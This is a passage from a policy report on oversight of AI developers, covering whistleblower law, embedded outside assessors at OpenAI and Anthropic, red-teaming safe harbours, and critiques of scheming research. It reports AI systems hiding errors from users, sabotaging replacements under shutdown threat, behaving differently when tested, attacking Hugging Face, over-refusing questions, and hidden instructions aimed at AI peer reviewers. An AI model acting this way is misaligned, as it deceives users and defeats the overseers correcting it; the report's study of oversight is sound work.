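| Section 43J of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 | In force | Makes a contract term void if it would stop a protected disclosure | Criticism that is not a protected disclosure |
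| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety staff who warn the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about catastrophic risks or breaches of the law | Warnings to the press or to private organisations |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026, under that act's timetable | Workers who report breaches internally or to authorities, and sometimes to the public | Risks that break no rule |
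| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced in May 2025; Congress had not passed it by the end of that year | As introduced, reports to regulators, Congress or managers about lawbreaking or serious dangers from AI | Warnings to the press or to private organisations |

In Britain, a protected disclosure has to give information that the worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show a certain kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Before telling a newspaper, the worker usually also has to raise the matter internally or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A DeepMind researcher with evidence that the company had hidden a dangerous fault could probably speak despite the contract. A researcher who thinks Google should not work with armed forces at all would find it much harder to use section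 43J, because the work may be legal.

In the United States, a worker's legal protection depends heavily on whom they tell. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, wrote after OpenAI's dismissals that existing law protects Californians who report to the government or inside their company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one, as Nolan reports. METR and Redwood Research are private, so on Bullock's reading the law would not have protected the three dismissed workers for what they shared with either organisation.

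The three also raised concerns inside OpenAI, which SB 53 treats separately. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes all three. They would first have to show that their internal warnings concerned a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and then that the warnings probably contributed to their dismissal. If they showed both, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The AAUP recommends the same standard of proof for dismissing a professor, but the university would have to meet it without the professor first proving anything.

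The EU's directive gives more protection to people who issue public warnings. It covers them if authorities have failed to act on a report, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. It also requires an employer who penalises someone after a report to prove that the penalty wasn't retaliation. However, the leading American developers employ most of their researchers outside the EU, and DeepMind's staff in London can't rely on the directive either.

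### Disagreement that breaks no law

Most scientific disagreements involve no accusation of rule-breaking. Suppose a researcher thinks the company's test for deceptive behaviour is too easy and that the model only appears safe, while a colleague thinks the test is good enough. The researcher may be right, and the question may matter a great deal, but choosing a weak test is rarely a crime or a breach of legal duty. If the researcher is fired for publishing the criticism, whistleblower law probably won't help. Tenure would protect a professor who published the same sort of criticism.

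Uncertainty makes it even harder for a safety concern to qualify as a protected disclosure. British law covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety is "likely" to be in danger, and an appeal tribunal has read "likely" in the same provision to mean more probable than not. Balesni's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would, on its own, fall well short of that test, however serious the danger. Whistleblowing laws mostly deal with known wrongdoing, whereas safety researchers spend much of their time on dangers that may never occur.

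Widening the law to protect every scientific disagreement would let a researcher who does poor work criticise a test shortly before a performance review and then claim retaliation. Judges would also have to decide technical questions that experts have not settled. Universities avoid these problems by asking other scholars to judge whether a colleague is competent, and by protecting opinions whether or not they are correct. A developer could promise its safety staff similar protection in their contracts, including a right to criticise its methods publicly as long as they reveal no secrets.

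### Why companies keep secrets

The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to safety researchers as much as to anyone else. A leaked model design helps rivals, and spies are interested too. Weeks before the dismissals, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. A leak can also make AI less safe, because if Astra's rumoured technique does make models harder to monitor, describing it in detail would help other companies build models with the same fault.

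Confidentiality also helps outside assessors. Companies will show assessors more if they trust them to keep secrets, and one leak could lead a developer to restrict access for all of them. Employees who get a document without permission and pass it to a friend at a non-profit may therefore damage the cooperation they support, even if the friend never shares it.

An employer may also have good reasons for not explaining a dismissal. Former staff have a right to some privacy, and a detailed public accusation could lead to a defamation claim. OpenAI was also answering a subpoena from California's attorney general and facing a federal inquiry at the time, so its lawyers would have been especially careful. These reasons explain its public silence, but not why it would refuse to tell the three researchers privately, in writing, what they had done.

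### Clear rules and vague ones

People who don't know exactly what a rule forbids usually avoid more than it forbids. Suppose a safety researcher could have 100 useful conversations with outsiders in a year. The company wants to ban 20 of them because they would reveal secrets. Another 40 are allowed but touch on sensitive subjects, and 40 are plainly harmless. If losing the job would be as bad for the researcher as missing 200 conversations, the researcher will avoid any conversation that seems to carry more than a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of dismissal.

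| | Clear rule | Vague rule | Vague rule after an unexplained dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of a harmless conversation | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Perceived risk of a sensitive but allowed one | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Perceived risk of a forbidden one | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Conversations that take place | 80 | 40 | 0 |

The vague rule prevents 40 conversations that the company did not want to stop. After a colleague is dismissed without explanation, the other 40 stop as well, even though the rule has not changed. The numbers are invented, and real people don't all behave like this. Some will speak out of conscience whatever the risk, and some will wrongly think a forbidden conversation is safe, so a vague rule can also let secrets out.

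The public gets most of the benefit from such conversations, but the researcher alone faces the consequences of a mistake. A small risk is therefore enough to silence someone, particularly if they have shares or a visa that depends on the job.

There are some signs of this at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell assessors what was really happening. Both are parties to the dispute, and the colleagues haven't spoken publicly. Their silence could reflect fear, company policy, or a belief that OpenAI was right. An anonymous survey by an outside body, repeated over time, would help distinguish between these explanations.

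A good rule has to be narrow as well as clear. The clause that Kirsch posted clearly prohibited all criticism, but there was doubt about whether a court would enforce it. One DeepMind employee thought that if it was unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". Google may have reused a standard clause without thinking about it, but the clause would still intimidate a cautious employee.

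Anthropic's instruction to staff about METR is closer to this. Under it, employees should share information unless it falls into an excluded category, so they don't have to justify each conversation. OpenAI could do the same and limit staff to approved channels, which would settle whether they may use Signal in future.

No list can cover every case, though. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. In a case like that, a company could appoint someone to answer staff's questions within a day, keep a written record of the answers, and promise not to punish anyone who followed them. The record would protect a researcher who had asked first, and it would help the company show when someone had shared more than they were allowed to.

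## Outside access and peer review

Outside researchers can criticise a developer without risking their jobs, but to check its claims they usually need things the developer controls. Suppose a company says its new model doesn't deceive the people who run it. To test this, an outsider needs the model, its training records, conversations with staff, enough computing power for experiments, and permission to publish. The company can weaken the test by withholding any of these.

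### What each kind of access reveals

Anyone with an account can prompt a public model, but its safeguards may hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside assessors access to early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. The reasoning can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which may not be obvious from its answers.

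Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. A model might pass every test and still have learned to hide its mistakes, because hiding them earned a better score in training. Company staff also know which tests they abandoned and which results worried them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

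Some checks are too expensive for outsiders to run. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested whether criminals could retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few organisations outside the largest developers could run those experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. Reviewers can spot a badly designed experiment, but they have to trust that the company ran it as described.

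When outside assessors need a company's permission to publish, the company can limit what everyone else learns. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with assessors, which required them to get its written approval before publishing. Under these terms, both the output of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves were confidential, so an assessor could not freely tell readers how restricted the work had been. OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it deserves some credit for making the wording public.

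Until recently, most outside testing took place shortly before a model's release, through the same kind of interface that customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that this misses risks that depend on how a developer uses its models internally. The July attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test inside OpenAI, is an example. GovAI recommends embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's. This can also be safer for the company, because sensitive material stays on its premises.

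METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and see their unedited reasoning, and told METR how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

### Terms of access at OpenAI

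The first of two pieces of work that METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI initially allowed the researchers two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The researchers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. A longer visit would have let the researchers check more of it themselves.

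In the second, a trial of embedded assessment from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

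On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of such systems. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of the summer trial and of ordinary use of a public model. "Unclear" means that public accounts don't settle the point.

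| Arrangement | Duration | Who sets the scope | Who picks interviewees | Who may redact | Can the outsider disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a public model | Until the company closes the account | The researcher, within the terms of service | No interviews | Nobody | There are none |
| METR and Redwood, summer trial | Three weeks | OpenAI and the assessors | OpenAI made some technical staff available | OpenAI | No |
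| Apollo Research | Four months | OpenAI and Apollo, who agreed on four claims to test | OpenAI, though Apollo may suggest people | OpenAI, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Goodfire | Unclear | OpenAI and Goodfire | Apparently no interviews | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR, November agreement | Unclear | OpenAI and METR chose one training run, within which METR sets priorities | Apparently no interviews | Unclear | Unclear |
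| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI keeps results on internal models private | Unclear |

Ordinary users have the most freedom to publish, but they also have the least information to report. METR and Redwood saw far more in the summer, but they could not tell readers where OpenAI had removed something. Apollo's terms are better in this respect, because readers will at least know when missing evidence has weakened a conclusion.

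Apollo's six researchers have less freedom when they talk to staff. They may publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that it declined. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches the researchers, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That makes Apollo almost useless to an employee who wants to report a problem in confidence.

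Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a serious fault. If the company approves 30 employees at random, the chance that they include at least one of the 10 is about 26 per cent. If it approves 300, the chance is about 97 per cent. A real company wouldn't choose at random. The chance might be higher if it picked the staff who know the most about the subject, or lower if it left out those who complain.

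The other three agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR proposed. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, but cannot publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish. According to the blog thezvi, this looks a lot like contract work. The blog also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI worth over $5 billion. Refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may still receive another offer, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

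The four assessments may well find faults in models and safeguards, but none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi also points out. To detect drift from those commitments, somebody would have to compare what the company promised with what its managers decided, and would need records of decisions more than access to models.

### From pledge to contract

The agreements followed much broader promises. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI soon described more limited access. Its principles that month called for an agreed scope and for access proportionate to legal, security and intellectual property constraints, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*.

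The November terms fall short of Altman's promise. Employees can normally speak to colleagues without asking permission and read the company's Slack, where much of its work takes place. Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors had access to Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that its rules balance access against security and confidentiality. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include secure on-site work, a dispute process, and cooling-off periods to deal with conflicts of interest.

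Confidentiality is a serious concern because evaluators may work for several rivals and outsiders can be easier to hack. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Such risks are a good reason to make assessors use company devices, but a weaker reason to choose whom they may interview, since an assessor whom OpenAI trusts with source code already knows more valuable secrets than most employees could reveal. Slack is harder to share because it mixes safety discussions with legal advice and customers' data, but OpenAI could remove the channels containing legal advice or customers' data and let assessors search the rest on site.

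Anthropic has come closer to meeting its pledge, at least for one assessor. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware, and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover. The company became more open about publication as negotiations went on.

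Anthropic keeps its models' architecture, customer data and legally privileged material off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter a great deal, because the dispute over OpenAI's Astra was partly about whether its design made its reasoning harder to monitor. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports, however, that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the risk justifies it. METR's staff at Anthropic do not share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

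Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside assessors. METR is the only one in the highest tier, and the others have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier would see more than those in the lowest and could publish without approval, subject to redactions that they could challenge in public.

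METR has already published reviews of other parts of that risk report. Its 5 November review examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and NPR reports that the review led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish it is some, but not strong, evidence for the protection hypothesis, because a report that Claude is accelerating research also advertises Claude.

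Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI can choose their assessors and end their visits when a contract runs out, whereas a bank can't do either with its examiners.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who use a public model through an ordinary account don't have to sign a contract with an assessor's conditions, but they are still bound by the developer's terms of service. These terms commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which safety researchers often need to make. The company can close the account of a researcher who breaks the terms, and researchers may also fear a lawsuit.

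In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for outside researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from those whose accounts the company had closed. Hundreds of researchers and others signed a letter supporting the idea.

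A company's promise binds only that company, so a law would protect more people. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, but this policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits. The policy also fits research that finds security holes better than research showing that a chatbot encourages delusions. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for AI researchers from the ban on breaking digital locks. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over accounts, not the ban.

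A useful law would therefore have to protect researchers from account closures as well as lawsuits. It could cover those who report serious flaws to the developer first, avoid other people's data and do no more damage than the test requires. Attackers would claim to be researchers, so the law would have to judge good faith by conduct, not job title. Even a generous law wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or training records. It would mostly help researchers whom no developer has invited, who are also the least likely to hold back for fear of losing an invitation.

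### When competitors test each other

Rival developers have the skill and computing power that most outsiders lack. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both released their results on 27 August. For the tests, both companies turned off some of the safeguards that normally surround their models.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI tested Anthropic's models for traits including resistance to manipulation and the invention of facts. In the tests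 for invented facts, Claude models made few errors but refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions.

Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly believable, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. A company's tests also reflect its own assumptions about good behaviour, and a rival with different assumptions may notice what those tests miss. But the two companies examined only models that the public could already use, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

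OpenAI and Anthropic also depended on each other's goodwill. That August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing. Rivals that can retaliate may prefer to find moderate faults in each other. They may also both want to avoid examining harms that would bring regulation to the whole industry. Tests between competitors are therefore useful alongside independent assessment but a poor replacement for it.

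### Peer review at the speed of AI

Peer review, in which other experts examine a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, doesn't require a company's invitation, but it relies on volunteers having time to read. Computer science papers are dense, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly have ChatGPT do the reviewing. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, condemned the practice. It also forbade authors from responding by hiding instructions in their papers for an AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict.

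Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for ICLR, a leading AI conference. Human reviewers aren't very consistent. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, another AI conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23 per cent of them, and about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than many readers assume.

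Even a careful reviewer usually sees only the paper. If a developer reports that an unreleased model attempted sabotage in 2 per cent of trials, the reviewer can question the definition of sabotage but can't repeat the trials.

Researchers now largely post preprints, papers that have not yet been reviewed, instead of waiting for conferences. Many people see the important ones on social media before a conference takes place. Safety researchers also use LessWrong, an online forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Informed readers there can point out a mistake within hours, and according to Transformer, the discussions are detailed, in good faith and faster than anything in a journal.

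People outside the AI safety community may never see its discussions or be able to join them. To become a member of the Alignment Forum, a researcher has to gain the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. David Krueger, a Montreal professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability seldom engage with the established literature and keep rediscovering existing methods.

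Personal ties strengthen the field's reliance on trust among existing members. AI safety research is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers at developers, non-profits and funders often share offices, homes and friends. This helps them work quickly because they don't have to vet strangers. But a critic may be judging a friend's paper, and a newcomer with a good objection may not know whom to send it to. Longino's conditions for useful criticism include public forums and equal intellectual authority. The field's online forums meet the first condition fairly well, but its reliance on existing members' trust makes the second difficult to meet.

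### Scheming models and signing apes

Outside critics can draw on knowledge that insiders lack. In July 2025 the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *Lessons from a Chimp*, which compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language. A model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The researchers were independent of the AI companies but knew the field, because the institute studies the same risks.

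In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers taught signs to several apes and reported striking successes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan, she signed "water" and then "bird". Some people thought she had invented a word, but she may just have been naming the water and the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded in 1979 that he mostly copied his teachers' signs to get rewards. Enthusiastic researchers had focused on the best anecdotes and interpreted them generously.

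Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research risks the same errors. They say researchers rely too much on vivid single cases, often lack a clear theory of what scheming is, and assume their conclusion by describing models with words such as "wants" and "knows". They also think a small, close-knit group that already expects dangerous AI is prone to find it. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they warn of "an ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". They want better evidence because they take the danger of scheming seriously.

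They ask researchers to state hypotheses clearly, report how often a behaviour occurs, and include control conditions. For example, suppose a model sabotages its replacement in 12 of 100 trials after learning that the company plans to shut it down. To test whether the motive is self-preservation, researchers can run another 100 trials without the threat of a shutdown. If the model sabotages its replacement in 11 of those, the threat explains almost nothing, and confusion is a likelier explanation. If it does so in none of them, the case for self-preservation is much stronger.

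Some of the criticised papers had already answered part of the criticism. One common objection is that researchers order a model to achieve its goal at any cost and then express alarm when it obeys. Apollo Research's 2024 study of scheming did give such instructions, but it also ran versions without them and found rare cases in which models still schemed. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios in its blackmail experiment were artificial and that it had not seen the behaviour in real use. Its researchers wanted to discover what a model might do before it had the chance, and a single well-documented case is useful for that purpose because it shows that something can happen, though not how often or why.

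Later research has included more of the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues want. Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This makes both alarming and reassuring results harder to interpret, since a model might behave better or worse in a test than it otherwise would.

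An incident at OpenAI has also weakened the complaint that the evidence is contrived. OpenAI reported that during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that told future versions to hide errors from users. Nobody had set this up as a test of scheming. The cause is still open to question, because a model could write such notes as part of a plan or because similar notes had happened to earn rewards. One of Apollo's tasks at OpenAI is to find out whether training gave models an incentive to behave this way. That requires training records that neither Summerfield's group nor any ordinary peer reviewer could demand.

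The comparison with apes has limits. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence, which nobody could do with Washoe, so good controls are much easier. Overlooking a scheming model could also do a great deal of harm, whereas crediting a chimpanzee with too much grammar did little. That is a good reason to investigate weak evidence early, but it doesn't justify describing weak evidence as strong. A field that repeatedly overstates its evidence will find it harder to be taken seriously when it has better evidence.

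### How much academics can add

Academics have the secure jobs and the habit of criticism that outside review needs, but most ignored alignment for years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion of the field to suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Some early claims on LessWrong deserved scepticism, but most critics didn't examine the claims closely enough to tell which ones. As a result, academic freedom led to very little scrutiny of the field.

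Academics who work on AI safety may depend on a developer's goodwill. A professor with early access to one company's models can publish papers that other researchers can't, and may hesitate to risk that advantage. Academics are more independent when they study models that anyone can download, or check a developer's published figures and reasoning, because no company can stop this work. However, these methods can't establish what happens inside a company.

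Peer reviewers can also share an author's mistake. About 71 per cent of participants in the survey by Bo and colleagues worked in universities. Technical researchers in the survey valued studies of human participants less than others did and collaborated less across disciplines. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric", such as an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100 that may not measure harm at all. If a paper's author and all three reviewers trained in the same methods, they may all accept such a scale.

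Adding more academics of the same kind would do little about this. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism was useful because they knew the history of psychology, and a clinician or an accountant might notice other things. Those reviewers would need a technical colleague to tell them when an objection rests on a misunderstanding, so it is probably better for them to review in mixed teams than separately.

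### Pay, access, publication and answers

Assessors need funding that doesn't depend on whether the company likes their work. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and others, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that developers should not own or govern their assessors, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for several assessors in each company, who should be free to say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

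OpenAI's 2025 principles already ruled out payment based on results. That isn't enough, because an assessor who gets the same fee for every verdict may still hope for another contract. Accenture is a harder case. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic is to pay Accenture's AI business, Faculty, to evaluate its models, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Accenture also has a partnership to help businesses adopt Claude, which seems to be the kind of other business that the letter objects to. Anthropic says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

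METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which shows that independent funding on a useful scale is possible. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still doubt its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's founder and several of its researchers have worked at leading developers, which is partly why they know what to look for. Using several assessors with different backers would address concerns about independence better than searching for one with no ties.

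Assessors need access for long enough to see how a company changes. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week visit can show that a safeguard worked in November, but a company might relax it in January when a competitor releases a stronger model. In October METR proposed that developers also let assessors interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would do the most to fill the gap in OpenAI's present terms.

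A developer can grant all of this and then ignore the results, so it should also be required to respond to them. OpenAI has done so voluntarily at least once. When outsiders reviewed its experiments on gpt-oss, it recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. After the summer trial, it told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the faults affecting the safeguards it relied on in practice, but they had not verified the fixes. Developers should have to reply to each finding in writing by a deadline and let the assessors test any fix.

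Assessors and managers will sometimes disagree about a danger that can't wait for the next quarterly report. GovAI calls for clear ways to escalate such a dispute. An assessor could take it first to the company's board and then, if the board did nothing, to a regulator with the power to delay a release. Without the second step, the board that oversees those managers could dismiss the warning, and the public might learn of it only after the model was in use.

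## Whether companies have kept to their stated safety values

OpenAI's outside assessors aren't checking whether the company keeps its promises, but anyone can compare what a developer has published with what it did later. This requires knowing the wording and date of the promise, what changed, who inside the company objected, and whether they had any power to stop the change.

A company breaks a promise when it acts against it while it is still in force, and revises a promise when it changes the wording first. A revision can be a reasonable change of mind if the company has learned something it could not have known earlier and the new wording still serves the original purpose. It looks more like drift if the main change is that the promise has become harder to keep.

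### OpenAI's computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. The promise didn't cover computing power that OpenAI acquired later, so if the company's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the total.

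OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never got close to a fifth. The report relied on unnamed sources, but Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, also said when he left that month that the team had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups, with more than three years of the pledge left. The company could still have spent the computing power on similar research elsewhere, so it probably broke its promise, but this isn't certain.

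Leike had to ask for computing power because he couldn't allocate it himself. Sutskever had more authority as a board member, but he lost his seat after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. The team was free to study alignment but lacked chips, which OpenAI also needed for its products after ChatGPT's success, so the academic freedom of a tenured professor would not have solved Leike's problem.

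OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, changed more openly. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the risk remaining after safeguards as medium or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework and added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Aleksander Madry, who led the preparedness team, had moved to other work in July 2024, and by December 2025 Altman was advertising for a new head.

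That is a revision, and perhaps a sensible one, but OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival had been careless enough to justify lower standards. The leadership changes don't show that anyone broke a promise, though they leave fewer people in charge who remember what the original authors intended.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though these self-reported incidents are not confirmed attacks.

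Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other organisations' systems. He said the attack was the predictable result of "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major developer has identified. He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

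If the case goes ahead, the state may obtain internal documents that no assessor has seen. They could show whether staff warned managers about the testing environment and who overruled them, which would be better evidence of OpenAI's culture than either side's statements. The penalty of $2,500 for each violation is small for OpenAI, but the state is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. The case may also discourage developers from making firm commitments, because vague goals are harder to prove deceptive.

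### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

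In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it had ruled out for its AI. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles mention human oversight and international law but do not rule out any category of use. In 2026 Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon. More than 600 employees signed a letter of protest and Google DeepMind's staff in London voted to unionise, but the company's military work continued.

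Google had dropped the 2018 promise before it made the agreement, so it didn't break a promise that was still in force. It is less clear that the change of mind was reasonable. Supporters can argue that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's progress in AI made it more important for democracies to have the best technology. That is a serious argument for some military work, but it doesn't explain why Google also had to drop its promise on surveillance. Google also knew in 2018 that armed forces wanted AI and that its rivals might supply it.

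When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders, including Hassabis, reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Eleven years later Hassabis, who still led DeepMind, defended Google's decision to remove its own restriction. Pressure from governments and competitors probably explains the removal better than control over researchers, because the employees who objected did so openly and still could not prevent it.

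### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence that a developer will accept a loss to keep a stated value. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The company therefore stood to lose much more than its Pentagon contract, which was worth up to $200 million.

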